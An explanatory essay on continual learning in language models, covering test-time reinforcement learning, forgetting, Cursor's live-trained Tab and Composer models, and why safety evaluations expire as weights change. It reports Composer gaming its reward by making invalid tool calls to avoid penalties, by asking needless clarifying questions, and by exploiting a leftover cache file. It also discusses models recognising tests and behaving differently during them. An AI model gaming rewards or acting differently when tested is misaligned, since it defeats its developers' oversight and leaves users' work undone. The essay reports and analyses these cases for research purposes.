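Reinforcement learning at test time needs a reward, but the correct answer to a new problem isn't known. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model answer the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if it gave that answer and 0 if it didn't. GRPO then uses these rewards to change the weights, as it would if the correct answer were known.

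Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model makes eight attempts. The table shows three possible results.

| Answers | Majority | Advantage of majority answers | Advantage of the rest | Attempts with the right reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 five times, 9, 10, 15 | 12 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| 10 four times, 12 twice, 9, 15 | 10 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2 of 8 |
| 10 twice, 3, 7, 9, 12, 15, 20 | 10 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 5 of 8 |

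If the winning answer is right, the vote works as well as an answer key. If it is wrong, training makes it more likely and the right answer less likely, so it will probably win the next vote by more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and tries to break it by checking answers with software tools before they count. The danger is greatest when a model makes the same mistake consistently, which *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns about.

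The third case illustrates what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". The vote is wrong, but most of the other answers are wrong too and correctly receive no reward. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, started training on the 2024 AIME, the vote picked the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct.

That second figure is less impressive than it looks because the model's answers were right only about 13 per cent of the time. A scorer that gave every attempt zero would have been right about 87 per cent of the time and taught the model nothing. In the third case, GRPO still makes the wrong answer, 10, more likely and the right answer less likely. The benefit must come mainly from questions where the vote is right, and from habits learned on those questions that help on others.

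### How much the voting method achieved

The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the AIME and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A version of Llama that DeepSeek had already trained to reason improved from 51.7 to 69.2 per cent on the AIME. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored almost as high as it did after training with the real answers.

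Zuo and colleagues found that models trained with rewards from their own majority votes beat their original majority vote, in one case by more than 20 percentage points. Learning only to give the original majority answer every time could not have produced this gain. As a model improves, its votes improve too, which gives it better rewards to learn from. Training on one set of problems also raised scores on others, so the models learned more than a list of answers.

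Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3 per cent of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on them, it solved 71.2 per cent in an average of 624 tokens. It must already have been capable of the mathematics in many of these problems, and training may have taught it to stop and give an answer. On the hardest problems, where it presumably lacked more of the necessary mathematics, it gained 16.8 percentage points, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

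The method failed in some other cases. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8 per cent of the AIME problems before training and none afterwards. Poorly chosen settings could also make training fail. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) argues that voting amplifies noise when agreement is weak, and proposes rewarding an answer only if it wins clearly. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still lack a formal account of when the votes are reliable.

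Nothing resets the weights after this training, so an operator could keep them. But Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each set of problems, going through the AIME set 80 times, and left learning from a continuous stream of new problems to future work. The reward also differs from an animal's, because whether a monkey gets juice doesn't depend on what it believes, while the vote only reflects what the model already tends to think.

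### Why new learning can damage old learning

To learn throughout its life, a system has to keep its changes and add to them. A network with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why this is hard. Task A has the inputs (1, 1) and needs an output of 2, and task B has the inputs (1, 0) and needs an output of 3. With both weights at 1, the network gets task A right. Training on task B raises w₁ to 3 and doesn't change w₂, because its input is zero. The network now gets task B right, but its output on task A is 4 instead of 2.

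This is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. The network can solve both tasks with weights of 3 and −1, but training on B alone doesn't push it toward those weights. Mixing in examples of task A, which is called rehearsal, would push it there. Replay during sleep may do something similar in the brain.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rehearsal in a language model. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights, so a small range of values around each stored weight rounds to the same number. The method stores new facts by adjusting the weights within those ranges, so rounding them again restores the released model. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3 per cent of what it had learned from its first batch of facts. When each update also included a sample of the earlier material, it retained 84.8 per cent.

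But even with rehearsal, the model became worse at learning new material, which is called a loss of plasticity. In a longer procedure that restored the room for new changes after every second batch, the model kept at least 92.8 per cent of what it first learned from each earlier batch, but its score on new material fell from 0.761 on the first batch to 0.376 on the sixth. A second run showed a similar decline. Some of the loss may be specific to the method, because each update uses up part of the narrow range in which the weights can move. Rehearsal also means that each update has to fit both old and new material.

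### Twenty facts in sequence

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested the simplest kind of accumulation by teaching Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, 20 invented facts one at a time. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

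They compared training on the same statement repeated in two formats with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The test questions were new, and some required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict marking, a model got no credit for replying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, because it had recalled the fact but not used it.

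After training on the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19. Training on varied examples raised this to 46 per cent. Even then, on questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, the model scored about 46 per cent from its weights alone, compared with 77 per cent when the relevant fact was in the prompt.

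The way the model learned an old fact hardly affected whether the fact survived. The material for later facts mattered much more. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others:

| First fact taught with | Ten later facts taught with | Questions on the first fact answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| repeated statement | repeated statements | 9.0 |
| varied examples | repeated statements | 7.8 |
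| repeated statement | varied examples | 47.8 |
| varied examples | varied examples | 44.2 |

Training on varied examples may help partly because it changes the weights less than the same number of steps on one repeated sentence. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of the change, so the benefit may come from smaller changes as much as from variety.

The model partly retained the facts it could no longer use. Learning a fact from repeated statements raised the probability the model gave to a sentence stating it. For facts on which it later failed every question, a median of 69 per cent of that increase remained. In about 69 per cent of its wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. The newer fact seems to have interfered with the older one, although the researchers did not show that the older fact could be recovered.

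Training the model on 20 facts about imaginary metals also made it worse at other tasks. Even with varied examples, its score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and following formats fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent. A person who learned the same facts would not normally get worse at arithmetic.

### Learning where to store new information

One remedy is to train the model to choose which weights to change. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, had a model with 28 layers read a passage and name up to ten layers to update. During training, the system tried ten such choices for each passage and scored each one:

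reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

With λ = 1, a choice that gives 40 per cent accuracy on the new passage but lowers accuracy on earlier ones by 5 percentage points gets a reward of 0.35. The system kept the best update and used the changed model for the next passage. After 50 passages, it used the scores to train the original model to make better choices.

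The researchers then tested the model on 100 new SQuAD passages, with one choice for each and no further reward. They measured its accuracy on questions about each passage immediately after the update and again after all 100.

| Method | Accuracy immediately (%) | Accuracy after all passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the passages | 28.17 | 28.17 |
| An earlier method, SEAL, applied in sequence | 13.70 | 1.30 |
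| Learned choice, no penalty for forgetting | 34.30 | 14.64 |
| Learned choice, with the penalty | 35.40 | 20.46 |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.78 | 20.10 |

The penalty for forgetting clearly helped, but the last column shows that the model ended up worse at these questions than before it learned any of the passages. When the model learned to choose which layers to update, it retained hardly more than when it always updated the last ten, though it learned each new passage better.

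The results were better with long documents, which the system read in segments of 2,048 tokens and stored one after another. On 40 documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the updated model answered 42.3 per cent of questions correctly without the text, compared with 38.0 per cent for the original model with the full text. On 20 longer documents, the figures were 37.0 and 35.5 per cent. The samples are small and the differences modest, but the results suggest that weights can store a single document about as usefully as the context window, although keeping a hundred unrelated passages is harder.

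### Learning from the model's own answers

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argued in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues cite the paper for the related finding that a model forgets in proportion to how far an update moves it.

A calculation shows why these two findings might occur together. Suppose a model has a 0.30 probability of writing its own correct solution to a problem and a 0.001 probability of writing the textbook's. If training makes one of these solutions certain, the KL divergence between the new model and the old is −ln 0.30 = 1.2 for the model's own solution and −ln 0.001 = 6.9 for the textbook's. Reinforcement strengthens a solution the model already produces, so it can succeed with a smaller change.

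Reinforcement learning also teaches a model less new information. A model with no training on Zorvathine will rarely produce the answer that the metal melts when cooled, so there will be almost no correct answers to reward. Part of the reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting may therefore be that the model learns less.

Self-distillation tries to teach a model new information while changing its weights only slightly. It works like DeepSeek's on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is a copy of the model that is given the new fact or a worked example. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues give the teacher a demonstration. Dong and colleagues' puzzle-playing models learned in a similar way.

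The test with 20 facts gives this approach only partial support. When the model learned from answers the teacher had written in advance, it later answered 13 per cent of questions about earlier facts correctly. When it learned from its own answers, it got 27 or 31 per cent right, depending on how the researchers measured its difference from the teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on varied examples did better, at 46 per cent. The teacher for each new fact was the model as earlier updates had left it, so it could have passed on some of the damage from those updates. None of these versions used reward, so the test doesn't show whether reinforcement itself protects old knowledge.

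### Building on earlier learning

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers worry too much about forgetting, and that they drew their conclusions about it from small networks trained on many tasks. In wider networks, each task tends to change fewer weights, and different tasks push the weights in less conflicting directions. Pretraining reduces forgetting further, and helps more as models grow. In some studies, a network that seemed to have forgotten a task still represented it internally, and retraining only the output layers brought much of the ability back.

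Lampinen is similarly optimistic about plasticity. Standard techniques, such as keeping activity within a normal range and preventing weights from growing too large, already reduce the loss of plasticity. Some researchers think the problem comes partly from experiments that switch abruptly between tasks, whereas the world usually changes more gradually.

The evidence from test-time updates is less encouraging, but it doesn't refute him. The sequential tests of facts and passages used models with about 4 billion and 7 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. The finding that forgotten facts leave a trace in the model's probabilities fits his view. But his best evidence comes from developers who train on huge, varied collections of text and problems. An update from one conversation or one fact is much narrower, and the 20-fact test suggests that narrow training is especially harmful.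 A very large model may handle narrow updates too, but that needs to be tested.

Lampinen considers cumulative learning the harder problem. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may improve her understanding of the old ones. None of the accumulation tests above measured either effect. They measured whether learning the twentieth fact erased the first. Byrnes makes a similar complaint about the field.

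Lampinen suggests that developers could combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them when it needs them and eventually distils them into its weights. Alternatively, he thinks they may have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns in context and what it learns in its weights, so that it learns at every timescale, as the brain does. Hope is an early attempt to remove that boundary. Lampinen adds that a system may not need continual learning to reach any particular goal, since a model can produce new insights in mathematics even if it learns a new field less efficiently than a mathematician would.

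### Answers to the six questions

1. Does reward drive the change? In test-time reinforcement learning it does, but the reward is the model's agreement with itself. The other methods learn from text, a teacher or a document, and reward at most trains the model beforehand to choose where to store things.

2. How soon after the outcome does the change come? Sometimes almost at once. A hypernetwork can produce an adapter in a fraction of a second, while reinforcement by voting needs many attempts and repeated passes through the problems.

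3. Does the change last without re-reading? Yes, for as long as the operator keeps the changed weights. Tandon and colleagues' model starts each text afresh, and an adapter has to be loaded before it has any effect.

4. Does it alter which thought comes next? Reinforcement by voting does, as the much shorter answers show. Most of the other methods mainly add facts.

5. Can later learning build on earlier learning without loss? Not yet, in these tests. Rehearsal and varied examples reduce forgetting, but the models still lost earlier facts, general ability or the capacity to learn more.

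6. Does the change come from the learner's own experience? It can, because one copy of a model can train on its own attempts or on one user's documents. The experiments mostly used prepared facts and problems, not a model's experience with the people it serves.

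## Reinforcement from live users and its effect on testing

Cursor, a programming-software company, updates its models' weights based on how users respond to them. It has described two such systems, Tab and Composer, on its blog. The company reported the results itself, and no outside group appears to have checked them.

### A model that learns when to show nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, the model can display a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data on which suggestions people accept.

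Bad suggestions interrupt people, and a cleverer model wouldn't prevent all of them, because the code on the screen sometimes doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next. Tab therefore has to learn when to show nothing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability that the user will accept, then showing a suggestion earns on average:

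0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only if p is above 0.25. If a suggestion has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing it is 0.15. At 10 per cent, the average is −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. The sizes of the two rewards set the threshold. If Cursor wanted a threshold of 40 per cent, it could use 0.60 and −0.40. The model doesn't need to be given p, because the rewards favour behaving as if p were known.

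Cursor updates the weights with a policy gradient:

∇J = average of R × ∇log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model does, R is the reward, and J is the average reward that training tries to increase. Each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose the model shows 100 suggestions in similar situations and users accept 40. The total reward is 40 × 0.75 − 60 × 0.25 = +15, so the model becomes more likely to show such suggestions. If users accept only 10, the total is −15 and the model becomes less likely to show them. This method can use a single suggestion and the user's response to it, whereas GRPO needs several answers to the same question.

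The formula holds only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release the model after every update and collect new responses. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. According to Jain, most other companies release a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If that 28 per cent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Tab seems mostly to have dropped suggestions that people didn't want. Jain does not give the actual acceptance rates, and other differences between the two models may have contributed to these changes.

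### Tab and the brain's gate

Tab's decision to show a suggestion resembles the output gate in PBWM, which controls whether a stored item affects behaviour. An accepted suggestion makes Tab more likely to show similar ones, just as a dopamine burst strengthens Go synapses, and a rejected suggestion makes Tab less likely to do so. In both systems, the balance between reward and punishment determines how readily the gate opens.

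But Tab's simplified reward includes no prediction. A suggestion that was almost certain to succeed still earns 0.75, whereas a fully expected reward causes no dopamine burst. Tab also has no separate gate, since the same weights produce the suggestion and determine whether to show it. Jain contrasts this with GitHub Copilot, a rival that in 2022 used a small separate model to filter suggestions. The filter took 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked anything that scored below 15 per cent. A separate filter is closer to the brain's anatomy, where the basal ganglia gate what the cortex represents, but Cursor preferred to use what Tab had already learned about code.

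Showing nothing always earns zero reward, so the reward doesn't indicate whether the user would have accepted a withheld suggestion. If Tab withholds suggestions too often in some situation, training can reveal the mistake only if Tab still occasionally shows one there. Policy gradient methods rely on some randomness for this reason.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor first trains it in simulated programming environments, but simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor avoids this problem by using real interactions.

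In each cycle, software records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through automatic tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, users get the new version. The process takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version that Cursor is updating.

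Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but the rewards are noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress. Someone who corrects Composer in the morning could be using a changed model by evening, but almost all of the change would come from other people's responses.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which different users get different versions at the same time.

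| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These gains are modest. If 80 per cent of edits had previously stayed in the code, a relative increase of 2.28 per cent would raise this to about 82 per cent. Jackson and colleagues do not report the starting rates, the number of users, the uncertainty or how many updates the gains required.

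### Why live training comes last

In Sequoia Capital's spring 2026 interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says Cursor teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation before releasing it to users. Live training can't create a model from nothing, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide any feedback.

Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the training infrastructure, adds that a simulation can supply the 16 or 128 attempts at each task that GRPO compares. A failed simulation wastes some computing time, but a strange response to a user spoils that person's work. Cassano says live training is also inefficient because processors sit idle for long periods while Cursor waits for new data.

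Dzhulgakov calls live training the "cherry on top". It adjusts a Composer model that already works well, whereas the rewards of daily life shape an animal's behaviour from the start.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

A model games its reward when it learns to get a better score without doing what the developer wanted. In one of two cases that Jackson and colleagues describe, Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from Composer's training. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because it then never received a negative reward.

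Suppose success earned 1, failure earned −1, and Composer had a 20 per cent chance of completing a task. A genuine attempt would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. An example with a broken call was discarded, which amounts to earning 0, so breaking the call was better. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken calls as failures. In this example they would then earn −1, so a genuine attempt would be better.

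The other case involved needless questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to ask users for clarification instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to resume editing, and its editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

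In both cases Composer found an action that carried no risk of punishment, much as Tab does when it shows nothing. That works for Tab because a missing suggestion inconveniences the user little, but an agent that avoids the task is useless. Soni and Frank's simulated networks developed a similar problem when they left a memory stripe empty because storing colours had so often been punished.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with gaming its reward, because real users notice when it doesn't help them. They also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. That condition is hard to meet. A user who gives up on Composer and finishes the job alone sends no dissatisfied follow-up, so dissatisfied follow-ups could become rarer while the product got worse. Transformer compares continual learning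 to social media feeds, which already adapt to people's interests in real time, and quotes Lambert's worry that a rapid, personalised feedback loop owned by a company could lead to "dystopian outcomes".

### What Cursor has changed since

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Like Composer 2, it started from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has made public. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits the improvement to better training methods and harder simulated tasks, with 25 times as many of these tasks as Composer 2 had.

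One of the new methods addresses the problem of assigning credit within a long attempt. If Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, this one mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond there as it would have with the hint. Cursor combines this training on a single step with the ordinary reward for the whole attempt.

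Composer gamed its rewards in simulation as well as in live training. In one kind of simulated task, it had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. It once found a leftover cache file and worked out the format, which let it recover details of a deleted function. In live training, however, users receive the faulty version before Cursor repairs it.

The Composer 2.5 post does not mention live training, so it is unclear whether user responses contributed to the new model. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch. A larger model would take more computation to update every few hours, but SpaceX gives Cursor access to many more processors.

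### Learning from written feedback

Cursor's method depends on turning behaviour into a number, but two research methods from 2026 use text instead. In one of them, Online Experiential Learning, Dong and colleagues trained their puzzle-playing models on written lessons. The table shows how often, after one round, a model with about 4 billion weights solved Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target.

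| Material from earlier games | Success with the material in context (%) | Success after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Full record of the games | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Written lessons | 18.2 | 21.4 |

The full records hardly helped, probably because most of what happens in one game is irrelevant to the next. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, a smaller model improved from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7 per cent with lessons from a larger model. In the simulated bank, by contrast, Mistral did better with notes from the stronger Sonnet than with its own. Advice from a stronger model may help only if the weaker one can follow it.

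The model that trained on its own answers also kept most of its performance on an unrelated instruction-following test, while a version that copied the teacher's answers got steadily worse. But the games were tiny, with a three-by-three Frozen Lake grid, and no people were involved.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn from users' remarks, which are harder to interpret than an outcome such as falling into a hole. One message can contain several kinds of feedback. For example, a user may correct a factual error in an explanation, ask for an analogy with a kitchen, and then request a poem about something else. The correction should change how the model answers everyone. The kitchen analogy suits some readers, and the request for a poem has no bearing on the quality of the explanation.

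Li and colleagues have the model split each message into parts and label each one. A part is a "Fix" if every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, and a "Spec" if only some correct answers would. Anything else is "Null", and the model doesn't learn from it. Two adapters on frozen weights then learn separately. One learns the Fixes as default behaviour, and the other learns from the Specs to read a finished answer and keep it or recommend a change.

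The adapter that reviews answers has to learn when to leave them unchanged. When Li and colleagues trained it only on cases that needed a change, the full system's score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7 to 57.6 per cent. With the complete training, the adapter changed fewer than 20 per cent of answers on every test.

With simulated users, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score on new tasks from 49.2 to 55.9, and a 14-billion-weight Mistral model's from 49.8 to 53.2. Four systems that stored notes instead of changing weights all did worse than the original models. A second round of feedback, on the updated model's answers, improved the results further.

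Feedback from 15,000 real conversations produced less consistent gains. The Mistral model improved by 3.8 percentage points on the instruction-following test. But on new requests from the same kind of users, an automatic judge preferred its answers to the original ones only about 1 percentage point more often than before. The original answers came from other models, so the feedback concerned mistakes that this model might not have made.

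Real feedback was also less useful than simulated feedback. A language model rated the feedback fully usable in 97.0 per cent of the simulated tasks but only 50.4 per cent of the real ones. The gap remained when Li and colleagues compared similar kinds of task. Experiments with simulated users, including the second round of updates, therefore probably overstate how much a deployed model could learn.

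### Deployed practice and the forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. By December, the best-documented case of a released language model learning from its users was still Cursor's. Its Tab model had been doing so since 2025, and Cursor had extended the idea to Composer, a more capable agent. Both learn from pooled user responses within one programming product. Jackson and colleagues say they are still only exploring how to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

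Other deployed AI was further from continual learning. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* (2026) quotes Farhad Abtahi of Sweden's Karolinska Institute, who says most AI medical devices are locked after approval and don't learn from new data. Every improvement requires retraining and validation.

Research advanced faster than products did. The Rio Times describes a November experiment at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. In the preprint on a model that edited its own weights, the model chose to submit only three edits across eight sessions, and the smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Both were experiments on mathematics rather than products that learned from use.

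Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. If a product only has to keep improving through use, Cursor met the standard before his forecast year began. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, sets a higher standard in Transformer. He wants a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and learn without overwriting what it already knows. Neither Cursor's products nor the research methods above do all of this. On the public evidence, the forecast failed for general-purpose models, unless Amodei is right that long context windows can do the same job.

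### Why test results expire

Developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities before release. The results apply to the checkpoint tested, so they become a less reliable guide to the model in use as its weights change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues this using an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns from users for six months.

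During that time, security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with CodeBot, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request. Many have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. CodeBot may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. The original report no longer describes the model, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to make it less safe.

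These cases are hypothetical, but Composer's needless questions show that live rewards can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend. The model became too cautious, and Cursor was tracking the editing rate. A change in behaviour that nobody measures could go unnoticed for much longer.

Cassano says that a model sometimes works out that it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently than it does with real users. He was describing ordinary training, so this problem also weakens tests of models with fixed weights.

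The Oxford essay adds that a harmful lesson is harder to remove from weights than from a store of documents. An operator can delete a dangerous document, but a habit in the weights may depend on many of the same numbers as useful abilities, and researchers don't know how to remove it reliably. A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is also stored in the weights, so later learning can damage it.

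A developer can still go back to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a model learns a harmful behavior in update 40 and the developer notices after update 90. Restoring checkpoint 39 removes the behavior, along with everything useful from 51 updates, or about eleven days of learning at Cursor's pace. If the developer has kept the data and can identify the harmful examples, it can retrain without them. Li and colleagues' design makes a complete reversal easier, because deleting the adapters restores the original model, but it doesn't make it easier to remove a single learned behavior.

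### Testing each checkpoint before release

The main reply to the Oxford argument is that users of a system like Cursor's always talk to a fixed checkpoint, which the developer can test before it replaces the previous one. The Oxford essay accepts that tests of a conventional model remain valid until the next update. According to this reply, a five-hour cycle is a faster version of the usual arrangement, and the argument applies in full only to a model whose weights change during use without any check.

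Medicine offers a model for such checks. Newsbeast describes AEGIS, a framework for updating medical AI that Karolinska researchers published in October 2026. It applies preset rules to each new version, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. A separate alarm can flag the version already in use for closer examination.

Speed is the main problem with applying this to Composer. One checkpoint every five hours would mean about 1,750 a year. Automatic tests can keep up with that, but experts can't if they spend days trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues say their automatic tests look for regressions, and CursorBench is the only one they name. They do not describe any tests for dangerous abilities or weakened refusals.

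Small changes could also accumulate without causing the model to fail any single test. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. With 200 test requests, the standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 200), or about 0.7 points, so a comparison with the previous checkpoint would almost never detect the decline. After 50 updates, the rate would be 94 per cent, which a developer could detect by comparing each checkpoint with the original model instead of the previous one.

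The Oxford essay similarly proposes limiting how far a model can move from its tested state before it needs a full evaluation. It also suggests logging what the model learns, separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety, and checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. That check could reveal damage before behaviour changes, but the essay says researchers don't yet have mature tools for it.

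If conversations from continuous testing entered the training data, the model might learn to pass the tests. A developer can reduce this risk by excluding those conversations and keeping some tests secret.

Testing every checkpoint therefore keeps evaluation possible, but it limits the speed of learning to that of the slowest test the developer considers essential. That test may take hours for a programming assistant but could take weeks for a general model that might help with weapons, which would return the developer to something like the ordinary release cycle. The Oxford essay described continual learning in the most capable models as still far off in January 2026, so there may be time to develop faster tests.

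### Answers to the six questions

1. Does reward drive the change? In Tab and Composer it does, and the reward comes from real users. The two research methods learn from text without a numerical reward.

2. How soon after the outcome does the change come? Within about two hours for Tab and five for Composer, by Cursor's figures. A single response has almost no effect until Cursor combines it with many others.

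3. Does the change last without re-reading? Yes, because it is in the weights, although Cursor can replace or withdraw a checkpoint.

4. Does it alter which thought comes next? It alters when Tab makes a suggestion and whether Composer edits or asks a question. Cursor teaches Composer to reason beforehand, in simulation.

5. Can later learning build on earlier learning without loss? Each checkpoint starts from the last, and Cursor tests for regressions. It has not published evidence on how well older abilities survive many updates.

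6. Does the change come from the learner's own experience? It comes from the model's own interactions, but pooled across users. Nobody gets a version that has learned mainly from them.
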